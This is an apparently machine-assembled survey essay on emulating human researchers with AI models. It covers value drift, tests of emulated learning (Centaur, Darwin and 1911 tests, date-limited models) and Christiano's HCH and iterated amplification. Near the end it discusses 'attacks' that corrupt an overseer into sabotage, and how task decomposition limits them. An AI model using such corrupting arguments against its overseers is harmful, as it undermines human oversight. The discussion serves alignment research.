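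A conclusion can have a lot of one of these and none of another. For example, all eight runs might agree on something that she could not begin to follow. Both spread and distance are problems for Yudkowsky's character Fred, a hunter-gatherer. Fred would need years of teaching before he could say how to program a safe AI. Different possible Freds would learn different things and write different programs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Even so, today's Fred would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, though he has never heard of AI or paperclips.

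Yudkowsky would let a distant self forbid things much more readily than command them. If our unimaginably distant selves had an 80 per cent chance of treasuring cheesecake for reasons we could not grasp, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy any. On this principle, a laboratory should take seriously an emulation's warning against using a model, even if the emulation cannot yet explain it, but should want an explanation before following a positive recommendation. The principle assumes that wrongly doing nothing usually does less harm than wrongly acting. That is often true of a new procedure, but less true when the laboratory already relies on an old one that may be faulty.

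He also proposed a stricter rule for people, who tend to meddle in each other's lives. A friend should act on what Fred "would" want only as far as Fred would readily agree. If the laboratory applied this rule to the emulation, it could act only on conclusions at short distance and would have to discard the restated question, her most valuable finding.

### Four standards for acceptable change

A person can change a lot for good reasons or a little for bad ones, so measuring how far the emulation has moved doesn't show which kind of change it went through. The change could instead be judged by whether each step was small, whether the earlier self would endorse the change, whether the later self does endorse it, or whether the process was sound, meaning that evidence and argument moved the person, without manipulation or exhaustion. Three things that might happen to the statistician's emulation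 show how these four standards differ.

Suppose an argument converts a researcher who has believed for twenty years that only a model's forecasts matter. A colleague shows her that two models with identical forecasts today can behave differently when the laboratory puts them to a new use. She spends a week looking for a flaw, finds none, and gives up the belief.

In a case of gradual indoctrination, the researcher's only correspondent works for a company that sells the model, and praises her drafts a little more warmly whenever she asks for less evidence. At first she wants 1,000 test cases before she will trust the model. Each exchange lowers that number by 2 per cent, so after a hundred exchanges she is satisfied with 133.

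*Abandoning the question.* After eighteen months she stops working on the laboratory's problem, because she would rather do pure geometry.

| Standard | Conversion by argument | Gradual indoctrination | Abandoning the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step is small | No | Yes | Yes, if her interest faded slowly |
| The earlier self would endorse it | Only after following the argument | Not if she saw where it ended | Probably not |
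| The later self endorses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The process was sound | Yes | No | Depends on why she stopped |

Checking that she changes in small steps gives the wrong answer in both clear cases. This test applies Parfit's continuity as a rule and fails in the same way, because each exchange with the salesman resembles the one before, even though a single cut from 1,000 cases to 133 would have appalled her. Comparing each state with her first day instead of the previous state would detect the indoctrination, but it would also rule out the honest conversion.

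Whether the earlier self would endorse a change depends on what we show her. She would reject the conversion if she saw only the conclusion, and although the whole argument would persuade her, by then she would have undergone the change herself and would no longer be the earlier self. The standard also favours whatever views a person starts with. Someone who had already been through the indoctrination would reject the careful reasoning that could undo it. The earlier self can more usefully approve a way of changing. The statistician might say on her first day that she will accept whatever she comes to believe by checking proofs and talking to critics, but nothing she comes to believe after a week without sleep. Her endorsement then amounts to her own definition of a sound process.

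### Whether endorsing one's own changes is hindsight

The later self approves in all three cases, which suggests that its approval is a poor standard. Commenters on Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argued about this. One was sure that his values had changed over ten years and expected a fast-running copy of him to diverge quickly. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change, so the divergence need not be bad.

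The commenter was unconvinced. He attributed about 70 per cent of people's endorsement of their own changed values to a tautology, since people value whatever they now value, and another 20 per cent to self-justification, which makes past decisions look more consistent than they were. He attributed only 10 per cent to real consistency, in which the earlier person, if asked, would have agreed that the later values were better. He could easily imagine a version of himself, after centuries of drift, that he would find horrifying.

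His opponent answered, "Skill issue, past me endorses current me." The commenter replied that a child of four or five would want the adult to spend far more on sweets and toys. His opponent had wanted to play with swords at that age and still did, and thought that minds are much more stable once they mature. The commenter granted some of this but still thought that preferences keep shifting over decades and that adults are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

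His percentages are guesses, but the tautology is real. The later self's opinion still has some value, though. Suppose 95 per cent of people who change their minds for good reasons are glad of it afterwards, and so are 90 per cent of people who were manipulated into changing theirs. By Bayes' rule, a report of gladness multiplies the odds that the change was sound by 0.95/0.90, or only about 1.06. A report of regret multiplies them by 0.05/0.10, which halves them. The later self's endorsement is therefore weak evidence for a change, but its regret is worth taking seriously.

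The claim that "past me" would approve is also hard to check. *It is not that human values are particularly stable*, a comment on how people carry their values into new ways of seeing the world, points out that people rationalise, so it is never fully clear what their true values were in the past. A person consults her earlier self through her present memory, whereas an emulation's builders could keep a copy from the first day and ask it.

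### What counts as a sound process

Soundness is the only standard that distinguishes the conversion from the indoctrination on its own. It also explains why the verdict on the emulation that gives up is doubtful. The process was sound if she stopped because she had proved the question ill-posed, but not if she stopped because months of failure had worn her down, even if the question really was ill-posed.

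She may also have stopped because she came to love geometry. No argument persuaded her, and nobody manipulated her. A definition that allows only changes caused by evidence and argument would rule out this one, along with most of the ways people acquire tastes, friends and vocations. It should also allow changes that come from experience and practice, as Callard's account of aspiration does. The emulation would then be like an employee who resigns to do something else. Nothing would have gone wrong with her as a person, but the laboratory's problem would still be unsolved.

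"Manipulation" is harder to define. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith considers the suggestion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. By that test, the salesman's praise is suspect, because it would have pushed the statistician towards any product his company sold. But so is people's attachment to whichever home town and family they happen to have, which few regard as brainwashing. The test also misses influences that work because of their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to him sees the book as brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him a better way to live.

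An emulation's surroundings matter as well as the arguments it hears. Yudkowsky did not want to project who someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell, because people ordinarily grow up among others. An emulation with only one correspondent is in a similar position. Each of the salesman's remarks may be true, but the problem is that he leaves things out and nobody else is there to supply them. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* mentions cruder failures, such as running a copy 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane, or torturing it into acting against its original.

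### Sound processes with different destinations

Even if everybody agreed on what a sound process was, it might not lead to a single outcome. Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary robot whose program has a slot containing the words "maximise paperclips". An engineer could make the robot much better informed and cleverer, then check that the contents of the slot had not changed. People have no such slot, and their beliefs, values and habits of thought are a jumble that reflection is supposed to make coherent. So nobody can check whether reflection preserved a person's real values by comparing the result with a list made beforehand.

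Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light ricocheting between tiny mirror-like machines. He cannot explain to the original what they compute, though he says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. He tells the original that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance is long. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or lost his way. Carlsmith also finds problems with each of three ways to pick out the right kind of reflection, which are to ignore the person's attitudes, to consult his current ones, or to consult the ones he would have after reflection.

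Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that one person has many ideal selves, who disagree. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship, interesting work and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investment banker who funds green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist, content with her comrades and her sense of purpose. The conservationist and the terrorist would horrify each other. Horne sees no higher viewpoint from which to judge between these selves, and concludes that the actual Greenie is free to choose which to treat as an authority.

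In the discussion of his post, Wyeth is similarly unsure that one person's values always settle into a unique state, and guesses that the result depends on the environment.

Suppose all eight of the laboratory's runs were sound. In each, the emulation had good evidence, honest colleagues and enough rest, yet five advise restating the question and three do not. The majority answer is no more what the statistician really thinks than the minority answer is. The laboratory can reasonably report a conclusion as hers if the runs agree on it. If they differ, it can tell her only what she might have come to think, and she would have to choose among the answers without having done the two years of study that produced them.

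## How can an emulated learning trajectory be tested?

A laboratory that acts on an emulated statistician's advice needs evidence that the emulation developed in a way she could have. Researchers have built models of particular people, volunteers in psychology experiments, and students, and compared the models with the people they represent. Most of these comparisons measure how well a model matches a person at one moment or predicts her next action, which is much easier than modeling how she changes over two years of study.

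### Interviews with a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes models of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views on current issues. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript, told it to answer as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own.

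In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the interview-based models matched 69.4 per cent of people's survey answers. Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3 per cent. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 79.5 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the interview-based models scored halfway between the simple guess and people's own consistency. Adding each person's answers to other survey questions raised the models' score to 72.8 per cent. In the economic games, no version of the prompted models did better than predicting that everyone would make the average choice.

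Park and colleagues also checked whether the models resembled the individuals or only people in general. They compared each model's answers with those the language model gave when it had no information about the participant. Models that knew only a person's demographic details agreed with these generic answers 75 per cent of the time and with the person 61 per cent of the time. Models given the person's interview and survey answers agreed with the generic answers 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time. An emulation of the statistician needs a similar check, because a model of a typical statistician could answer many questions as she would.

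The study did not require a model to learn. Park and colleagues used the two-week retest to measure how unreliable people's answers are, so a change of mind about religion in those two weeks counted as inconsistency. A model could match the retest score without being able to learn. *InterviewSim* (2026) instead uses archived public interviews and scores its models on held-out answers. Archived interviews often have dates, so a tester could build a model from a scientist's interviews up to a certain year, give it a record of what she read and did afterwards, and score it on her later interviews.

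### Predicting the next choice

Centaur, a model of how people behave in psychology experiments, comes closer to a test of learning. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. Many of the experiments involve learning, such as finding out which of two slot machines pays better by playing them repeatedly. They wrote out each participant's record as text and trained a version of the language model Llama to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices and results. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing.

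The researchers scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores mean that the models typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared, and it kept its lead when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets.

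To predict a participant's hundredth choice, Centaur uses the 99 choices she made and their results. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested what happens when Centaur has to use its own earlier choices instead. In one of their tasks, one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, but after 50 goes the odds swap without warning. People usually notice and switch machines several goes later.

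Suppose a person plays the first machine for 55 goes and the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is wrong only once after the first go. If the same model plays by itself, starting on the first machine, it never switches, so it matches her choices on 55 of the 100 goes but misses the change that the task was designed to measure.

Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the task better than Llama did, but it responded more weakly to the swap when it played on its own. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's own play looked more like real learning. The choices to be predicted in this task came from a simple learning rule, but two other tasks used human data. In one, people explore more when they have six goes left than when they have one, but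 Centaur did not. In the other, people sort cards by a rule that changes without notice. Centaur was much more likely than people both to keep using the old rule and to abandon the right one.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own choices and reported human-like results. In the exploration task, it averaged 54.1 points to people's 52.8. The average is weak evidence, because a player can earn as much as people do while exploring at the wrong times. But they also found that Centaur explored deliberately about as much as people do, which is harder to reconcile with Namazova and colleagues' result, so the evidence on that task is mixed. For the slot machines that swap, nobody has answered the criticism that some runs never adapted.

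Another critique, *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), suggests how Centaur can predict so well without learning as people do. It replaced the instructions for four experiments with an order always to answer "J". Instead of always predicting "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, though less well than with the real instructions. It probably relied partly on patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

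That may be good enough for some purposes. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated choices to find theories that also held for people. The experiment gave participants no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last. The paper lists that independence among the likely reasons for the success. Research is the opposite, since each of the statistician's decisions depended on what she had learned from earlier ones.

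### Simulated students

Teachers and developers of tutoring software want simulated students to practise on, so they have had to ask how a model can learn like a person. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) requires a simulated student to apply its misconceptions consistently. On everything else, it should perform at its assumed level, without using an expert's shortcuts or answering at random, and the limits of what it can do should change as it learns.

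*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examined 3,339 replies by students that language models simulated in 130 conversations with teachers. A prominent fault was competence leakage, which means showing knowledge or skill that the student was supposed to lack. More capable models generally leaked less. Making a model reason for longer did not reliably help, and it slightly increased leakage in longer conversations.

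Developers can make a simulated student keep its errors. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) describes an earlier system, BEAGLE, that tracks the student's knowledge outside the language model and deliberately inserts errors. BEAGLE repeated assigned errors 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 7.8 per cent for a plain prompt. But a simulated student that never gives up an error is not learning. It should keep the error after a poor explanation and drop it after a good one, about as often as the real student would.

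Few studies test emulated learning trajectories for individuals. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) examines whether a simulated student's misconceptions persist during a conversation and whether it revises its answers in a way that fits them. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one real learner's records and scores it on other records from the same learner. It also scores whether a simulated student reaches the right answer with a tutor's help. This does not show whether the real student would have reacted to that help in the same way, a question the paper leaves to controlled studies with real students. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reports that simulated and real students still differ in their errors and in how they learn, and that giving a simulator more information about the student does not necessarily make it more faithful.

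An emulation of the statistician that had already read the geometry textbooks would have the same trouble.

### How a one per cent error rate can lead to complete failure

The gap between predicting a person and acting in her place has a mathematical explanation, which Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out for systems such as programs that learn to drive by copying a driver. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the model's average error rate on the situations that the person herself encountered. If *J* is the total cost expected over the whole task, then

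*J*(model) ≤ *J*(person) + *T*²ε

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the last term is 100, which equals the total error from getting every step wrong. A model can therefore score 99 per cent when tested along the person's path and still fail completely when it follows its own.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the statistician's project consists of 100 decisions, and that her emulation would get the first one wrong and the other 99 right if it were in her position each time. Tested from her actual position at each step, it scores 99 per cent. Left to itself, it makes the wrong first decision and ends up in a position she was never in. Its training doesn't cover what to do there, so it may get the rest wrong too. If it instead has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and every decision after its first error is also wrong, it will make about 37 wrong decisions on average,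 compared with one if its errors didn't affect later decisions.

Mistakes do less harm when it is possible to recover from them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if one mistake adds at most *u* to the total loss when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra loss is at most *uT*ε. With *u* = 3, this limit is 3 instead of 100. But ε must now be measured in the situations the model itself reaches. To reduce it, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell let the model act, asked the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached, added her answers to the training data, and repeated this. The method worked well for a racing game and for Super Mario Bros.

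A researcher's emulated learning trajectory would be hard to test. Eighteen months into a project, the emulation of a statistician has learned things that she has not, perhaps from a teacher she never met. She can't say what she would do in its position without spending eighteen months reaching it.

The quadratic growth is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a model trained on whole records with the same kind of score that Binz and colleagues used can avoid it. In the simplest case, the extra cost is at most about

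*R* × ln(number of candidate models) / *n*

where *R* is the largest possible total cost and *n* is the number of complete records of the expert at work. The number of steps has dropped out, except through *R*. The result assumes that one of the candidates behaves exactly like the expert and that the same model acts at every step. With 1,000 candidates and 100 records, the extra cost is at most about 7 per cent of *R*. With one record, the formula gives nearly seven times the largest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. A researcher usually works through a given problem only once, and whether any candidate could learn as she does is exactly what Byrnes and Wyeth disagreed about.

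In some settings errors grow much faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems such as robots, whose actions are quantities like a force or an angle instead of choices from a list. It shows that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert behaves smoothly and the system itself tends to damp out disturbances. For example, an error of 0.001 that grows by 10% at each step exceeds 0.1 after 50 steps and 13 after 100.

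Their result applies when the imitator learns only from recordings, does not know how its actions affect the system, and acts smoothly on the current situation with at most a fixed amount of randomness. Imitators can avoid exponential error growth if they plan several actions at a time or vary their randomness with the situation. Simpler imitators can also avoid it if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system tends to amplify disturbances, no method that relies only on recordings can avoid it. An emulation that works in words chooses from a list, and for such choices error grows no worse than polynomially, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound. Exponential growth is a bigger concern for an emulation that has to do physical work in a laboratory.

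### A test that starts from a frozen date

A test of whether an emulation learns as a real person did has to let the emulation's errors build up and then compare the result with that person's development, so the person must have left dated records of it. A fair test would also hide everything after a certain date from the people building the emulation, which Kulkarni and Simon did not do with KEKADA.

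Charles Darwin, with his reading lists, letters and drafts of his theory, would be a good subject. The test could go as follows:

1. Freeze the emulation at the end of 1844. Its builders use only what Darwin had written or read by then, and somebody else keeps the later record.
2. Write down in advance what to compare: his opinions on particular questions at particular dates, the subjects he read about, his mistakes, and his final argument.
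3. Check the emulation against letters from before 1845 that the builders did not use. If it fails here, it was a poor copy to begin with, and its later failures will say little about how it learns.
4. Start a set of *guided runs*. The emulation receives the books, letters and results that Darwin received, in the same order. At each point the testers note what it would have chosen to do next, then give it what Darwin actually got.
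5. Start a set of *free runs*. The emulation chooses its own reading from a library of what was in print at each date, writes to whom it likes, and proposes its own experiments.
6. Start a set of *generic runs*. A model of a competent naturalist of 1844, built without Darwin's private papers, receives the same inputs as in the guided runs.
7. Compare every run with the record at each date chosen in step 2.

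In a guided run, the inputs are Darwin's, but the emulation keeps its own notes and beliefs, so a slightly wrong learning rule has fifteen years to produce visible errors. This is a harder test than Centaur's, in which the person's real choices replaced the model's at every step. A guided run still hides bad choices, because the emulation receives Darwin's reading whatever it would have picked, which doesn't happen in a free run.

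Free runs are also the hardest to arrange. Testers can supply Darwin's library, but his correspondents are dead, and models of them would add errors. Nobody knows the results of experiments he did not do, though testers could run some of these today and refuse requests for anything that was impossible at the time. A mathematician or statistician is an easier subject, because a computer can answer most of the questions she might ask.

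The detours are the most useful part of a trajectory to compare. Many people could reach a correct theory by other routes, but few would spend eight years studying barnacles along the way, as Darwin did. The measure that Murdock and colleagues applied to Darwin's reading could also be applied to the books chosen in the free runs. Darwin broadened his reading in 1854, and an emulation that never did so would resemble the Centaur runs that never switched machines.

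### What the results would mean

In a hypothetical test, the guided runs match an average of 36 of 50 dated opinions from Darwin's later papers, the free runs 27 and the generic runs 24. The guided and generic runs had the same inputs, so the 12-opinion gap between them would be evidence that the emulation had captured something of Darwin himself. The drop from 36 to 27 would mean that much of the agreement depended on giving the emulation Darwin's books in the order he read them.

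| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Guided runs match the record, generic runs do not | The emulation learns from Darwin's inputs more as he did than a typical naturalist would |
| Guided and generic runs both match | The inputs led to the answer, and copying the person added little |
| Guided runs match, free runs do not | The emulation chooses inputs badly, the library is too poor, or Darwin's path was one of several open to him |
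| Free runs match too | It both learns and chooses as Darwin did, unless it has later knowledge |
| Generic runs match better than guided ones | The personal material made the copy worse |
| Nothing matches | The learning rule is wrong, the model is too weak, or Darwin's path was an unlikely one |

Every run needs repeating, because runs with the same setup can end very differently. The repetitions also let testers judge the free runs by treating Darwin's life as one more run. With 19 free runs and the historical record, there are 20 histories, and the testers can calculate each one's average distance from the other 19. If the emulation were perfect and had the same opportunities as Darwin, his history would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the farthest from the others on average. If it is the farthest, the emulation probably differs from him.

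An emulation whose runs vary widely could pass this check too easily, because almost any life would fit among them. The testers should therefore also ask whether the record is closer to the emulation's runs than to those of the generic naturalist. A stricter comparison would replace the generic naturalist with an emulation of Alfred Russel Wallace. If Wallace's emulation matched Darwin's record as well as Darwin's own emulation did, the test would show only that Darwin's emulation resembles a gifted Victorian naturalist interested in species, not Darwin in particular.

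### Keeping later knowledge out

All of this assumes that the emulation of 1844 was not trained on the *Origin*. Any ordinary language model has been trained on it and on a great deal of commentary about it. Even if the emulation never mentions the book, this training may steer it towards the right puzzle or away from a theory that later failed, and the leaked knowledge would look like good judgement.

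The easiest remedy is to ask the model to forget. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model to assume it learned nothing after a certain date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models did not write convincing period text when asked. Training one further on about 200 period passages, for $29.50, improved the style, but readers could still tell its writing from real period text. The study concludes that the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism is to train a model from scratch on old text.

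Several groups have tried to train models only on text from before a cutoff date, but later information can still get in. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt's laws of the mid-1930s, and the larger one has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern text gets into the training data through documents misdated in library catalogues and through new introductions and footnotes in old books. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages also sometimes inserted modern facts. To train talkie for conversation, its developers used present-day Claude models to judge its replies and write practice conversations, which they acknowledge gave it some modern habits.

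A tester can check whether text from after a model's cutoff leaked into its training data by asking the model about dated events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a correct answer about an earlier event doesn't rule one out, since the model may have learned about it from a modern history book.

Another check doesn't require asking the model questions. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, measures how surprising a chronicle's account of each year is to the model, and divides this by how surprising the same text is to a modern model. Suppose the old model's figure is 2.0 bits and the modern model's is 1.6 for events up to 1820, a ratio of 1.25, and the figures are 2.4 and 1.6 for events after 1840, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio has grown by a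 factor of 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, as one would expect if the old model had never read about the later events. Dividing by the modern model's figure allows for some passages being harder than others, and using a single chronicle avoids confusing a change of date with a change of style.

These checks can detect leaked knowledge of later wars or emperors, but they are less likely to detect leaked ideas, which are a more serious problem for an emulation. Testers of a Darwin emulation would need questions about how later biologists thought, as well as about the outcomes of battles.

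Models limited to old text are also weaker than modern ones. Talkie did worse on average than a counterpart trained on the modern web, even on questions that made sense in 1930, partly because its training text was poorly transcribed. A model trained on texts transcribed by conventional software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. Much less text survives from before 1845. If an emulation of Darwin built on such a model failed to develop his theory, the most likely reason would be that the model was not capable enough.

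Date-limited models allow a clean test of learning something new. Levine and colleagues showed such models a few example programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after their cutoff, and asked them to write new ones. The models managed a few very simple programs. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, the model talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This test resembles, on a smaller scale, the missing-linear-algebra experiment that Byrnes proposed.

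Another approach is to disguise the problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues remove the technical terms from known discoveries and present them as puzzles, so that a model is less able to recite the solution from memory. This suits a test of general ability, but it would not work for an emulation of Darwin, because his notes are full of finches and barnacles, and removing them would leave too little of his thinking to emulate.

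Using a living researcher avoids leaks from the future. The builders freeze the statistician's emulation today, she works on her problem for two years and keeps her notes private, and then the testers compare her work with the emulation's. They would have to wait for her to finish, and the emulation would still have read geometry textbooks that she had not. A date-limited model can also have read more than the researcher, since many books that Darwin never opened were in print by 1844.

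### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test similar to the one for Darwin. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He regards success as a sign of artificial general intelligence. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a more general version in which an AI system would have to rediscover known breakthroughs on its own.

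Hassabis's test measures ability, not resemblance to Einstein, so any route to the theory would count. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the geometry he needed, and in 1913 the two published a theory with the wrong equations. A system that skipped these steps and went straight to the equations of 1915 would pass the test despite being a poor emulation of Einstein, while even a perfect emulation of almost any other physicist of 1911 would fail it.

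Hindsight can also enter through the wording of the task. Few physicists in 1911 thought gravity was the most promising thing to work on, so a tester who asks the system for a new theory of gravity gives it a valuable hint. Step 4 of the Darwin test has a similar problem, because a tester who fills the gaps in Darwin's reading lists will be tempted to include the books that turned out to matter.

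### One life is one path

Park and colleagues gave everyone the survey twice, so they could compare their models with people's own consistency. Nobody can rerun Darwin's life from 1844 to 1859, so we don't know how closely a perfect emulation of him should match the record. A score of 27 opinions out of 50 might be poor, or it might be as close as Darwin himself would have come if he had lived those years again.

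If an emulation runs freely and departs from the historical record, it isn't necessarily inaccurate. An emulation of Darwin might skip his work on barnacles, publish his theory in 1850 and spend the next decade defending it. It may be a bad copy, or Darwin may have done the same if he had received one more encouraging letter. We can't tell which from the historical record, because it contains only one of the ways he could have developed.

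Testing emulations of many researchers would help. Suppose builders used the same method to emulate 100 people, with 19 free runs each. If the method worked perfectly, the real history should differ most from the rest of the 20 for about five people. If that happened for 40 people, the method would be faulty. Passing this test would be evidence that the method works on average, but not that any particular emulation is accurate. The 100 people would also be an unusual group, since researchers whose notes survive in such detail are mostly those who succeeded.

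If the statistician is alive, testers can run small experiments to see how she responds to different teaching, which her diary cannot show. They could teach her ten short, unrelated topics, choosing at random whether each lesson starts with examples or with theory, and check whether her emulation predicts which order suits her better. But the lessons would last only hours, and the errors that matter in an emulated researcher may take months to appear.

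## Should an emulated researcher be allowed to change over long periods?

No test yet shows whether an emulation would develop over two years as the original researcher would have. A laboratory could respond by never letting an emulation run that long, either deleting each copy after a day's work or repeatedly returning to a saved copy that it trusts. It could also accept that the emulation will change, and either give it good conditions to change in or supervise it closely. Alignment researchers have suggested versions of all four designs, mostly to stop values from drifting. The designs also differ in how much the statistician's emulation could learn.

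### A billion copies, each at work for a day

Suppose the statistician has a machine that answers any question the way she would if she could use the machine herself. The copy of her inside the machine can therefore consult another copy, which can consult another. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this arrangement in 2016 and called it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

She would use it to divide up her work. She might decide that she could answer the laboratory's question if she knew three smaller things, and ask a copy to find out each one. A copy answers its question directly if it can. Otherwise it divides the question again, and the answers pass back up the tree. This works only if the questions keep getting smaller, because a copy that passes on its question unchanged starts an endless chain of copies that do the same.

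If each copy works for one day and asks ten questions, a tree of ten levels contains 1,111,111,111 copies, which together do about three million years of work. No copy works for more than a day after it is made, so none has time to change much. Christiano guessed that a tree of about this size could start without calculus and work out general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. A sceptic objected that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

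Nobody could run a billion copies for every question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method called iterated amplification, which can approximate the tree. In its simplest form, engineers train a model *A*₀ to answer easy questions as the person does. The person then answers harder questions with the help of several copies of *A*₀, and the engineers train a new model to reproduce those answers. They repeat the process:

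*A*ₙ₊₁ = a model trained to answer as the person would with copies of *A*ₙ to help

Each round adds a level to the tree without adding another layer of copies to run. In this form the model learns only by imitation, so the arguments that pure imitation is safe may also apply. The method assumes that people can divide a task even when they can't do or judge the whole task. OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person could split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the two considered together.

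### What small pieces protect and what they lose

Christiano wants to keep the pieces small for safety. In *Universality and security amplification*, he defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. He hopes that even the simplest attack on a careful person is fairly complicated. If so, no copy will encounter an attack as long as the group breaks every question into pieces simpler than that.

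Christiano measures the complexity of a question *Q* as −log *µ*(*Q*), where *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that a person making up questions at random would produce it. Ten people could try about two million questions a year on a volunteer, and he thinks that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as asking random questions. Testers could therefore check whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and unsafe with 10³⁰, but does not know where in between the danger begins. He also expects someone to find a better definition of complexity.

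These limits are tight. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a choice among 10⁸ possible questions carries about as much information as 27 letters, and a choice among 10³⁰ about as much as 100. An unfamiliar page of a geometry textbook contains far more.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that this loses too much. He gives the example of someone who can translate between French and English on sight but can't state all the rules she uses. Her knowledge is in the connections of her brain, and she can use it only by reading a whole sentence in context. If each copy sees only a word or two, none of them can translate as she does.

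Dai thinks the same is true of dividing up a task. To do a task well, a person has to understand what the request means, know how to carry it out, and keep the person who made it in control. All three depend partly on judgement that she can't put into words. Copies that see only fragments would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. Larger pieces would preserve the judgement but could also contain an argument that corrupts the reader. Consulting outside experts leads to the same problem, because a long exchange might corrupt the expert and a short one would miss most of what the expert knows.

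Christiano accepts that the group would lose some abilities, but he would still break tasks down. In effect this replaces the person with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. The group might no longer know French and have to consult a dictionary, but it could relearn the language from books and people and store what it learns in a form that no single copy needs to understand. He calls Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive. He also grants that his approach would leave open whether anyone can prevent values from drifting during long deliberation.

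Dai asked what people would still contribute to such a system, since a copy that handles only fragments is doing the work of a transistor and the designers might as well write the algorithm themselves. Christiano answered that a person restricted to small inputs can still do much more than hand-written code, and that amplification could make a very slow algorithm fast enough to compete. This is a fair defence of amplification as a way to build an assistant, but a weaker one of amplification as a way to emulate a researcher, because splitting the work into small pieces probably loses whatever makes the statistician unlike other competent people. Dai also pointed out that people revise their values partly through changes in their synapses, which nobody knows how to write down as instructions.

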